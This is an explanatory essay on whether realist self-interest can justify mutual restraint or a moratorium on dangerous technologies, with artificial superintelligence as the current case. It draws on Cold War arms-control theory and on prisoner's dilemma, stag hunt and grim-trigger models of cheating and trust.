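# Whether realist self-interest can support mutual restraint and moratoria on dangerous technologies

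## What do realists assume, and what counts as mutual restraint?

Realism is a family of theories in international relations. Realists hold that no authority stands above states and that states therefore act mainly to secure their own survival and power. Many people who oppose limits on a dangerous technology rely on these assumptions, whether or not they call them realist. They argue that a state that stops will fall behind one that does not, and that nobody can force the rival to stop too. Others argue from the same assumptions that if the technology could destroy the state that builds it, a state that cares about survival may want both sides to stop.

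The dispute is now about artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than humans at virtually all cognitive work. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, according to a Reuters story cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump's version of the argument, "whoever wins AI wins". *Why I think pause is impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the strictest version, that no rational, self-preserving actor can choose to pause, "regardless of how dangerous they think superintelligence might be".

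In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against racing while accepting the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They conclude that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers and of humans losing control of the systems. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, makes the more limited claim that a moratorium serves the state that joins it under certain conditions. Whether those conditions hold today is a separate question. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues in the same direction. Both camps argue from self-interest but disagree about what it requires states to do.

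### The five assumptions

The standard list comes from Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, derives the realist view of the world from five assumptions:

1. The international system is anarchic. Realists do not mean by this that it is chaotic, only that states have no government over them.
2. Every state has some offensive military capability, so every state can hurt others.
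3. No state can be certain of another's intentions. The other state may be entirely benign, but nobody can establish that beyond doubt, and intentions can change quickly.
4. The most basic motive of states is survival.
5. States are rational, in the sense that they think strategically about how to survive. They still make mistakes, partly because rivals hide their strength and their aims.

None of these makes a state aggressive by itself, and survival is a defensive aim. But together they make states fear each other, because a state has neighbours that can hurt it, cannot know what they plan, and has nobody to call if they attack. In an interview in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer calls this the "911 problem", after the American emergency number. States also look after themselves, since nobody else will reliably do it. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International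 Politics* (1979) shaped much of modern realism, called this condition "self-help". States still form alliances, but an ally may later become an enemy. They also watch their relative power, because the stronger a state is compared with its rivals, the less likely anyone is to attack it.

Waltz thought anarchy and the wish to survive were enough to explain why states compete for security. Mearsheimer objects that if every state wanted only to survive, and all of them knew it, none would have reason to fear another. So the explanation also requires the possibility that some state wants more. Mearsheimer adds that states cannot know each other's future intentions. If he is right, an agreement between rivals has to rest on what each can see the other doing and what the other would gain by stopping, rather than on what each believes the other will want in ten years.

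Realists disagree about how much power is enough. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer think that states seek as much power as they can get, because even a strong state can seldom be sure it is strong enough, and the most powerful state is the safest. Defensive realists such as Waltz think that states seek only enough power to be secure and care more about preserving the existing balance than overturning it. The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's 2001 book, describes the defensive view as qualified optimism, because it holds that all states can in theory be safe at once where geography, technology or social organisation favours the defender. Mearsheimer answers that in practice people struggle to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which is also why one state's precautions so often make another less safe (the security dilemma). A defensive realist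 can therefore call a deal that freezes a tolerable balance a success, while an offensive realist expects both parties to keep looking for a way to get ahead.

Still, neither school rules out cooperation between rivals. "No realist would argue that cooperation among states is impossible, even among adversaries," Mearsheimer says in the interview. He cites the arms control agreements of the Cold War and the August 1939 pact between Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which lasted less than two years. In his 1994 article, he names two obstacles to cooperation, which are states' worries about relative gains (what they gain compared with the rival) and about the rival cheating. He thinks rivals can strike a deal if it roughly reflects the distribution of power and settles the worry about cheating. Anyone who cites realism as proof that a moratorium is impossible is therefore claiming more than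 Mearsheimer, its best-known living defender, does.

### What self-interest covers

For realists, a state's self-interest begins with survival. An E-International Relations account of Mearsheimer's theory defines survival as territorial integrity and domestic autonomy, meaning that the state keeps its land and continues to govern itself. Jackson and Sørensen's textbook chapter *Realism* also puts national security and state survival at the core of the doctrine. Self-interest in this sense excludes a president's hope of re-election and a company's revenue, even when they influence what governments do.

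Conquest by a rival is only one of the threats to a state's survival. Jervis argues in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that hostile states almost always share some important military interests, because both sides can lose a war even if perhaps only one can win it. The danger can also come from something other than a state. Mearsheimer concedes in the interview that realism offers hardly any account of Al-Qaeda as such, because the theory has no place for non-state actors. Yet he also says that Washington must work with other governments, including Syria's, to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorist groups. That is cooperation with an unfriendly government for wholly selfish reasons. A technology that its own builders could not control would give states the same kind of reason to cooperate.

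Restraint motivated by altruism or moral duty is outside the concept. A government that gives up a weapon because using it would be wrong may be acting well, but its conduct does not support the realist case for restraint. Mearsheimer draws a similar line. He contrasts realism with collective security, in which states set aside their narrow interests and automatically unite against any aggressor. He treats liberal institutionalism differently because its proponents accept that states are selfish and look for rules under which selfish states can cooperate. Real governments have mixed motives and can keep one treaty for several reasons at once, so the test is whether a state would still hold back if it gave no weight to anyone else's welfare.

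### Kinds of restraint

Unilateral restraint means that a state holds back regardless of what its rival does. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, examines a current proposal, "pacing", under which the United States would run its most advanced AI research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. He argues that the country can do this and stay ahead because its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not a research lead of a few months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese laboratories trail by about six to seven months, but would trail by thirteen or fourteen without the help they get from following closely. If so, slowing the leader would also slow the follower somewhat. Both arguments depend on a lead that the United States already holds, so they offer little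 to a state that is level with its rival or behind.

In mutual restraint, each side holds back provided that the other does. The restraint can be tacit, and Jervis mentions the Second World War, in which enemies refrained from bombing cities at the start and from using poison gas throughout (Japan's use of gas in China is an exception). He cautions that one side or the other may have held back partly because it misjudged its own interests.

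A moratorium suspends a named activity for a set time or until a stated condition holds. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed one on nuclear test explosions from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. An arms limitation treaty lets the parties keep a weapon but limits its number, size or type, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for the battleships of five powers. A ban, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, forbids the weapon altogether and has no end date.

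People easily confuse pacing AI development with a moratorium. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to pace their progress. Kumari notes that he explicitly said this did not mean halting the training of models. Days later, Johnson objected to a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and deadlock

Whether selfish states can sustain mutual restraint depends on how each values the possible outcomes. In a simple game theory model, two states each choose either to hold back or to defect, which here means to build, test or race. A state gets T if it defects alone, R if both hold back, P if both defect, and S if it holds back alone. T, R, P and S are numbers that represent how much a state prefers one outcome to another.

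The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ in the best response to a rival that holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, where T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the best response is to defect. In the stag hunt, where R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=0, it is to hold back too. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a hare.

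An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. One finds the stable outcomes by checking, for each of the four combinations, whether either state would gain by switching. The table lists state A's payoff first, then state B's.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stable? | Stag hunt | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | No: either state gets 5 by defecting | 4, 4 | Yes: a state that defects drops to 3 |
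| A holds back, B defects | 0, 5 | No: A gets 1 by defecting | 0, 3 | No: A gets 2 by defecting, and B gets 4 by holding back |
| A defects, B holds back | 5, 0 | No: B gets 1 by defecting | 3, 0 | No: B gets 2 by defecting, and A gets 4 by holding back |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | Yes: a state that holds back alone drops to 0 | 2, 2 | Yes: a state that holds back alone drops to 0 |

If the states play the prisoner's dilemma only once, mutual defection is the only stable outcome, although each state would get 3 from mutual restraint and gets only 1 from mutual defection. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by holding back. Restraint is therefore a dominated strategy, which means that another option does better whatever the rival chooses. *Why I think pause is impossible* applies the term to a pause.

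*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous weapons. If both countries sign and comply, they keep rough parity. The minister's worst case is that their country complies while the rival secretly builds drone swarms and dominates the region. The paper also classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These classifications are modelling choices, and they largely determine whether self-interest appears to support restraint before anyone has examined what a particular technology would do to the states that build it.

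The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and which one the states reach depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back then yields 4p on average, while defecting yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. A state that is 60 per cent confident its rival will hold back should therefore defect, even though mutual restraint is its preferred outcome.

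Anarchy can push that threshold much higher. Mearsheimer warns that a state which loses in the short run may not survive to see the long run, which implies that S may be far below zero. With S at −10 and the other payoffs unchanged, the required confidence rises to 12/13, or about 92 per cent. But mutual defection may also be catastrophic. If P is also −10, racing offers no protection against a rival that races, and holding back is the better choice at any confidence above zero.

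Concern for relative gains can also turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint leaves no gap between the two states' payoffs, while a state that defects alone finishes three points ahead. If a state gives that gap more than a third of the weight it gives its own payoff, it will prefer defecting alone to mutual restraint. An offensive realist will suspect that most great-power rivalries have become prisoner's dilemmas in this way.

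In deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so no inspection or penalty can make an agreement on restraint work.

A realist who argues for restraint therefore has to show two things about the technology and the rivals in question. First, if a state knows that its rival is holding back, holding back too must serve its own interests better than defecting. Second, each side must have enough reason to be confident that the other is holding back, because a state with serious doubts may do better to defect even when it would prefer that both stop.

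## When does a self-interested state gain from limiting its own weapons?

A state gains from limiting its own weapons when those weapons would frighten a rival into a response that reduces the state's safety more than the weapons increase it. Most realists accept this in principle. They disagree about how often it happens, and about whether a state should refuse a limit that benefits it but benefits its rival more.

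### The security dilemma

John Herz, a German-American political scientist, named the security dilemma in 1950. The best-known account of it comes from Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Take two states that want only to keep what they have:

1. State A cannot be sure what state B plans, now or in ten years, so it buys weapons to protect itself.
2. The weapons could also hurt B, so B is now less safe, whatever A had in mind.
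3. B cannot be sure of A's plans either, so it arms too.
4. A knows that it only wanted protection and assumes that B knows this as well. It therefore reads B's arming as a sign of aggression and buys more weapons.

Both states end up poorer and less safe, although neither wanted anything that belonged to the other.

Jervis illustrates the second step with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping lanes, but the same fleet could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right about the German navy but often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany. For the fourth step, he cites Secretary of State Dean Acheson's testimony at a 1949 US Senate hearing on the treaty that founded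 NATO. Acheson said that the treaty threatened only aggressors, and that any country that felt targeted should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

Governments can also overlook mutual restraint. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan (T), if only Russia did (S), and if both did (P), and it favoured building. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build (R).

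Jervis uses the same payoffs to argue that restraint becomes more likely when mutual restraint brings greater benefits, a breakdown hurts more, and a state gains less by exploiting its rival. But he thinks the fear of being exploited (a low S) drives the dilemma most. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a vulnerable state has to act on its suspicions. The American quarrel over the hydrogen bomb was partly about this. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, whereas supporters expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. Jervis thinks conditions for cooperation are best when a state loses little if its rival cheats but a great deal in the long run if the agreement collapses.

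Some rivals, however, are aggressors rather than frightened defenders. Jervis notes that British leaders thought Hitler had only limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War. Their policy, which would have suited a Germany content with its position, failed disastrously.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis uses two variables to explain why the dilemma is more severe at some times than at others. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier for a state to destroy another's army and take its land than to defend its own. The second is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

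The balance between attack and defence affects arms races by changing how much a state must spend to offset its rival's new forces. Suppose offsetting each dollar costs 50 cents. If A adds $1 billion, B restores its position with $500 million, A answers with $250 million, and the combined increase never reaches $2 billion. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50 instead, the successive steps are $1 billion, $1.5 billion and $2.25 billion, and the race continues until one state runs out of money or gives up. The balance also matters in a crisis, because a state that expects war will want to strike first if attack is easier and stay on the defensive if defence is easier.

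Combining the two variables produces four situations, which Jervis calls worlds.

| World | Is restraint possible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attack favoured, weapons look alike | Hardly | Attacking is the best protection, and peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors |
| Defence favoured, weapons look alike | Often | New arms add more to the buyer's safety than they take from the rival's, so both can be safe at moderate levels |
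| Attack favoured, weapons differ | Yes, if the attacker's advantage is modest | Peaceful states can buy defensive arms and get warning when a rival does not, but attacks can still succeed |
| Defence favoured, weapons differ | Yes, easily | Peaceful states have no use for offensive arms, and a state that buys them reveals its plans |

Europe before 1914 came close to the world in which attack is favoured and offensive weapons look like defensive ones. Leaders had watched Prussia win quick, cheap wars under Bismarck and expected more of the same. They raced to arm, and once war seemed likely each wanted to mobilise first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that Europe could have been in the safest of the four worlds if its leaders had understood the weapons they had. Germany and France could both have fortified their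 borders and waited. So restraint depends on what leaders believe about a technology as well as on what it can do, and they may have to decide whether to limit it before anyone has seen it used.

Jervis thinks most of history resembles the world in which defence is favoured but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Fortresses usually protected a state better than armies could threaten it, but the armies that supported the fortresses could also march across a border. A state in this position learns little about its rival's intentions from the type of weapon the rival buys, but it can learn something from the quantity, and it can safely respond slowly.

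He gives a hypothetical example of a world where offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart but the attacker has the advantage. Suppose that both superpowers kept their nuclear missiles on submarines and that methods for hunting submarines worked very well. A peaceful state could show its intentions by not threatening the other's submarines, but it would be tempted to build forces to hunt them for its own protection and to assume that nobody could feel threatened by those forces. If submarines are hard to find, the same arrangement belongs to the safest world, because missiles on one side's submarines cannot destroy those on the other's and neither side has to match the other's numbers.

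Where states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, the obvious agreement is to ban the offensive ones. President Roosevelt proposed this to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933. Jervis admits that such treaties have been rare, either because states do not always want their rivals to be safe or because the distinction is too difficult to draw. Defenses can also help a state attack. Hitler built fortifications in the west so that he could act freely in central Europe, and Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, which could only hit planes that came within range, covered its attack on Israel in 1973. With nuclear weapons, the usual labels are reversed. A system that protects cities from missiles can be the threatening one, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack.

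Mearsheimer does not think the balance between attack and defence is a useful concept, as he writes in *Realists as Idealists*, his review of a later book by the defensive realist Charles Glaser (Mearsheimer, 2011). His doubt has some force, since European leaders misjudged the balance before both world wars, in opposite directions. However, this is an argument about how well leaders can judge the balance. If a weapon favours the defender and everyone can see that it does, Jervis's reasoning still applies.

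### The interest that enemies share

In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher credits them with the classical Cold War case for limiting nuclear weapons. They argued that two hostile states could use treaties and informal restraint to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it came, and spend less on preparing for it, all of which both governments could want for selfish reasons.

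The two superpowers obviously shared some interests, such as trade. According to Jervis, the argument was unusual because it found common interests in military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. In the late 1950s this could sound soft on communism. Schelling (2005), in an essay first published in 1960, answers that a Soviet gain is not automatically an American loss, because both countries can lose at once. Tobias Fella applies the same point to today's rivalries in The National Interest's *Nuclear Arms Control Is For Realists*, writing that arms control "was never for friends".

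Schelling and Halperin were most worried about weapons that give an advantage to whoever fires first. Suppose a state would lose 100 in a war if its rival struck first, but only 60 if it struck first itself, because it would destroy many of the rival's missiles. Let q be the probability that the rival is about to attack. The expected loss is 100q from waiting and 60 from striking, so the state does better to strike if q is above 0.6. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. Now suppose both sides protect their missiles so well that striking first only reduces the loss from 100 to 98. A state would then have to be more than 98 per cent certain of an attack before striking made sense.

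A selfish state may therefore want its enemy's missiles to be safe from attack. Jervis reports that some American analysts argued in the late 1950s and early 1960s that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters. According to Gallagher, Schelling and Halperin likewise preferred forces that could survive an attack, and reliable communications with those forces, to very large arsenals designed for a rapid strike on the other side's weapons.

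Jervis agreed with most of this but later concluded that it explained only a small share of wars. In his article on arms control, he says it is hard to find even one war that both sides would have called off right after it began. States usually fight over territory, dominance or ideology. The calculation about striking first also leaves out how a state expects to fare if peace lasts. If the state in the example expects to decline and lose 30 even in continued peace, its expected loss from waiting rises to 30 + 70q, and striking makes sense once q is above about 0.43 rather than 0.6.

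Jervis also notes that success has a side effect, because rivals that are sure no crisis can turn into nuclear war have less reason to avoid crises and small wars. He observes that arms control made its greatest progress when the Soviet Union liberalised under Gorbachev. The shared interest in avoiding nuclear war was decades old by then. It had made some agreements possible, but the larger ones also required a change inside one of the rivals, which a theory built on weapons and incentives does not predict.

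### Cooperation as self-help

The winter 1994–95 issue of *International Security* contained two opposing realist accounts of cooperation, Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* and Glaser's *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help*.

Glaser accepts that states live in anarchy and look after themselves. He objects that realists who recommend competition count the dangers of cooperating, mainly that the rival will cheat, but overlook the dangers of competing. A state may lose the arms race. Even if it keeps up, it may make its rival less secure, and an insecure rival is more likely to attack in a crisis or to seek more territory for protection. The state's build-up may also persuade the rival that it is facing an aggressor. A state that cares only about its own safety has to weigh these dangers against the danger of being cheated. When competing is riskier,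 signing an agreement is the self-reliant choice and requires no goodwill.

This argument is conditional, since Glaser also thinks a state should sometimes arm, for instance when cheating would give the rival a large military advantage. But he rejects the assumption that self-help means competition. A state may also learn about a rival's intentions from an agreement, because a rival is less likely to be planning conquest if it accepts limits that would ruin such a plan.

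In 1994 Mearsheimer rested his case on cheating and relative gains. In his 2011 review he accepts Glaser's theory for the sake of argument and adds another objection. He says that great powers have often been reckless by the standards of defensive realists. Imperial Germany, imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all started wars that destroyed them. The first state to take Glaser's advice would have to live among states like these. It could not rely on deterrence, since a reckless state may attack when attacking makes no sense, and it could not be sure that its allies would arrive in time. Mearsheimer concludes that a state in this position should try to become much stronger than all others and seriously consider preventive war against a dangerous rising power.

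He concedes that this could make the reckless states feel more threatened and behave more aggressively, which is the security dilemma again. His objection is also stronger against unilateral restraint than against mutual restraint. A state in a mutual agreement does not have to reform first, because it holds back only as long as its rival does. The rival's leaders may still misjudge their own interests and break a deal that was good for them. But Mearsheimer says in a footnote that he often sees strategic calculation where defensive realists see recklessness. If he is right, rivals do respond to incentives, and whether a particular agreement works depends on whether it gives them good enough ones.

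### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco made the other main realist argument against cooperation in his 1988 article *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. He was replying to liberal institutionalists, who thought that fear of cheating was the main reason states failed to cooperate. Grieco argued that they had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. Because a partner may later become an enemy, a state also has to consider who gains more. It may therefore reject a deal that would leave it better off, even if it is certain that nobody will cheat.

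He expressed this as a formula for the value, or utility, that a state attaches to a deal:

U = own gain − k(rival's gain − own gain)

The number k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose A would gain 3 from a deal and B would gain 5. If k is 1, A's utility is 3 − 1 × (5 − 3) = 1, and A accepts. If k is 2, A's utility is 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1, and A refuses, even though it would have gained 3. A is indifferent when k is 1.5. Grieco expects k to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, and in military matters than in economic ones.

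Negotiators can save such a deal by dividing the gains more evenly. If B gives up half a point to A, the gains become 3.5 for A and 4.5 for B. With k at 2, A's utility is now 3.5 − 2 × 1 = 1.5, so A accepts. If the gains are equal, k no longer matters. Worries about relative gains therefore rule out some deals, but not all. This fits Mearsheimer's view that rivals can agree on terms that roughly reflect the distribution of power. Arms negotiators can seldom transfer safety directly, as they could money, but they can change the ratios of weapons or trade limits on one kind of weapon for limits on another.

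Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. If a third state, C, is outside the deal, A might compare its gain with the average of the other two. B gains 5 and C gains nothing, so the average is 2.5, and A's utility with k at 2 is 3 − 2 × (2.5 − 3) = 4. By cooperating, A falls behind B but pulls ahead of C. If A refuses, B may make the deal with C instead, and A will fall behind both. Snidal's argument is persuasive for trade among many countries, but it applies much less when two powers are far stronger than everyone else and mostly compare themselves with each other, as in the Cold War.

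Robert Powell's reply, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), applies to two states as well. The states in his model worry about falling behind a rival only if the rival can use its advantage against them, which depends on how large the losses from fighting would be. Suppose A and B each hold half of something worth 10, and a deal would raise B's chance of winning all of it in a war from 50 to 60 per cent. War would then bring B 6 on average, minus its losses from fighting, while peace leaves it with 5. If those losses are less than 1, B will attack, so A is right to refuse the deal. If they are more than 1, B gains nothing from its advantage, and A can take the deal.

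Powell's condition leads back to Jervis's argument. Where defence is strong or war would be ruinous, a state can care mainly about its own gains, because a rival would struggle to turn extra gains into conquest. Glaser's reasoning likewise suggests that a rival that feels safer may be less dangerous. If so, the rival's gain in safety is partly the state's own gain, and Grieco's formula overstates the loss by subtracting all of it. The argument for refusing limits is strongest when a small lead could bring a quick and easy victory, but that is also when each side has most to fear from an unrestricted race.

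### Herz and Morgenthau on nuclear weapons

Some realists decided that nuclear weapons had made self-help obsolete. In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), Herz argued that the modern state had owed its authority to protecting its people behind borders that an army could defend. Bombers and missiles could now pass over those borders and destroy everything inside. A government could threaten revenge, but it could no longer protect its population by its own efforts. Herz wanted the superpowers to begin by respecting each other's positions. In the longer run, he thought, each would have to treat the survival of humanity as part of its national interest, because no nation could survive unless humanity did.

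Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) had taught a generation of Americans to think of foreign policy as a struggle for power, criticised governments in *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy* (1964) for treating nuclear weapons as larger versions of ordinary ones. An army can nearly always use more guns, but more warheads add nothing once a state can destroy its enemy completely. He also could not see what political aim would justify a nuclear war, since the war would destroy whatever the state was fighting for. By the 1960s he thought that the nation-state could no longer perform its most basic task, keeping its citizens alive, and that nuclear weapons required some authority above individual states.

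American officials had heard part of this argument even earlier. Gallagher describes a State Department advisory committee of the early 1950s, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, which considered unrestricted nuclear competition suicidal. But the committee thought Soviet nuclear weapons had made reliable international control impossible. It recommended that the two sides negotiate limits on the number and type of their weapons, so that neither had to fear a sudden knockout blow.

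Nuclear weapons made other realists more confident in self-help. Waltz argued that these weapons made states cautious and so made anarchy safer. Jervis pointed out in 1978 that a state that can always retaliate does not need to match its rival's arsenal, and that the United States was spending less than one per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. On this view, both sides could be safe without any authority above them. Herz himself acknowledged in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968) that he had become less certain that the territorial state was finished.

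The superpowers avoided nuclear war without creating a world authority, which counts against Morgenthau's conclusion but does not refute it, because they may have been lucky. The two groups agreed that no government could gain from an all-out nuclear war, and that a weapon which destroys its owner along with the enemy is of little use for conquest. They disagreed about whether fear of retaliation would be enough to keep governments careful. Even if it were, it would not prevent accidents, because it only deters a government that is thinking of attacking.

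### Arms control as a means to advantage

A less generous reason for a state to accept limits is that they may hurt its rival more. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes people who want disarmament, stability, or advantage, and traces each aim to a theory of why wars happen. Schelling and Halperin wanted stability because they thought certain weapons made war more likely. Those who seek advantage think aggressive states cause wars. If they are right, peace depends on peaceful states being stronger, and a good agreement keeps them stronger.

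A state can pursue advantage by demanding stricter limits for its rival than for itself. It can also propose equal limits on a weapon that its rival builds better, or use an agreement to postpone a competition until it is better placed to win. Maurer finds that American leaders privately judged Cold War proposals by how they would affect the two sides' relative strength, and he sees some evidence that Soviet leaders did the same.

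It is less obvious why the rival would agree. Maurer collects several explanations from the literature. The rival may be tricked, or its leader may need a treaty for domestic reasons. Each side may also gain a different kind of advantage, such as more ships for one and safer coastal waters for the other. Or each government may expect the agreement to favour it in the long run because their forecasts differ. His main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which some American officials supported as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology and others as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until Congress would pay for more weapons.

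These explanations weaken Grieco's objection. In his formula, both sides agree on how much each gains. But if A thinks a treaty is worth 4 to itself and 3 to B, while B thinks it is worth 4 to itself and 3 to A, each calculates a utility of 4 + k. The more each cares about being ahead, the more it likes the treaty, so two offensive realists could sign it.

The desire to gain or keep a military advantage can also prevent agreement. Gallagher writes that Reagan administration officials blamed the nuclear danger on untrustworthy Communist leaders rather than on the weapons, and so wanted American superiority. Later, the George W. Bush administration considered formal arms control dangerous if it got in the way of weapons the United States might need. Gallagher argues that technical analysis cannot settle these disputes because the two sides start from different beliefs about what their rivals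 want. She also criticises experts who assume that any treaty with enough support at home will be unacceptable to other countries. In her view, that assumption unintentionally helps those who oppose binding limits on American power.

Treaties signed for advantage are also less secure than treaties signed for stability. Maurer notes that people who seek stability usually want a limit to be permanent, because they think the weapon itself is dangerous. People who seek advantage expect to leave the treaty once circumstances change. If two governments sign because each expects to come out ahead, at least one may eventually find that it was wrong, and will then have a reason to withdraw.

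## What keeps a rival from cheating when nobody can enforce the deal?

A deal can collapse even if both governments prefer it to a race, because each may do better still by cheating in secret. No court can punish the cheater. The other government can retaliate by dropping its own restraint, but this threat deters cheating only if the potential cheater cares enough about the future and the violation would be detected soon enough.

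### The threat of retaliation

*Why I think pause is impossible* calls restraint a dominated strategy, which is true of a prisoner's dilemma that two states play once. But rivals usually face the same choice year after year, and each can base its next move on the other's last one. One strategy, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is for each state to hold back until it sees the other defect, after which both defect forever.

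Let d be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. Impatient governments have a lower d, and so do governments that expect the agreement to lapse soon anyway. A state that always holds back gets R in every period, which is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, or R/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later period. Holding back is at least as good if

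R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T=5, R=3 and P=1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state that values the next period at least half as much as the present one will therefore keep the deal, even if it has no goodwill towards its rival. This condition makes restraint possible but not certain, because two states that each expect the other to defect will defect in every period.

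This calculation assumes that the rival discovers the cheating after one period. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, allows for a longer delay, which includes the time a state needs to respond as well as the time it needs to find out. If the delay is m periods, the cheat collects T for m periods before it drops to P, and the condition becomes

dᵐ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

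If d is 0.9, the deal holds with a delay of six periods, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53, which is above the threshold of 0.5. It fails with a delay of seven, because 0.9⁷ is 0.48. A bigger prize for cheating shortens the longest delay at which the deal holds. If T is 9 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the deal fails at a delay of three periods.

Some critics of arms control think the weak point is the response to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to denounce violations or act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a rival can expect to receive T, the payoff from cheating while the other side complies, for several more periods after American intelligence has caught it.

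A grim trigger also leaves no room for mistakes. If a false alarm has a 5 per cent chance of ending the deal in each period, a deal that both sides keep will last only 20 periods on average. Governments can use milder penalties, such as copying the rival's last move (tit-for-tat), but they still have to agree on what happened. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, find that the two sides eventually cooperate if misperceptions are public, but can get trapped in conflict if they are private.

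### When one breakout wins for good

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate afterwards. If one successful breakout wins the contest permanently, the cheat gets the temptation payoff T in every period from then on, instead of the reward for mutual restraint R. T/(1 − d) is larger than R/(1 − d) for any discount factor d. Patience no longer protects the deal, because a patient state also puts a higher value on permanent victory. Fearon notes a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that gains power can cripple its opponents for good.

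But a breakout may fail. Suppose it gives the cheater a permanent win with probability w, and that otherwise the rival discovers it after one period and both states defect from then on. With the original payoffs and d at 0.9, a state does better by cheating if w is above about 0.44. Even an almost perfectly patient state will cheat if w is above 0.5. So to deter cheating on a decisive technology, the rival has to be able to discover a breakout and respond before it is complete. Inspectors who need a year to find a secret programme may be good enough if the programme needs five years to succeed, but they would be too slow if it needs six months.

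### How much trust is enough?

In a stag hunt, a state has no wish to cheat a rival that it knows to be holding back, so it needs confidence more than it needs a threat. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting yields pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better if p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S), which means that

p > (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T))

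P − S is what a state loses by holding back while its rival defects, and R − T is what it gains by holding back while its rival does too. With R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=0, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), the two thirds found earlier. A state can lower it by making itself less vulnerable to a rival's defection. If S rises from 0 to 1, the threshold drops to one half, so a state that is 60 per cent confident its rival will hold back should do the same. Raising R from 4 to 5 has the same effect.

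A rival may need to convince the other state that it will keep the deal. Promises are little help, because a state that planned to cheat would make them too. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that states can build trust with costly signals, which are actions that most states with bad intentions would avoid because they would risk or give up too much. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

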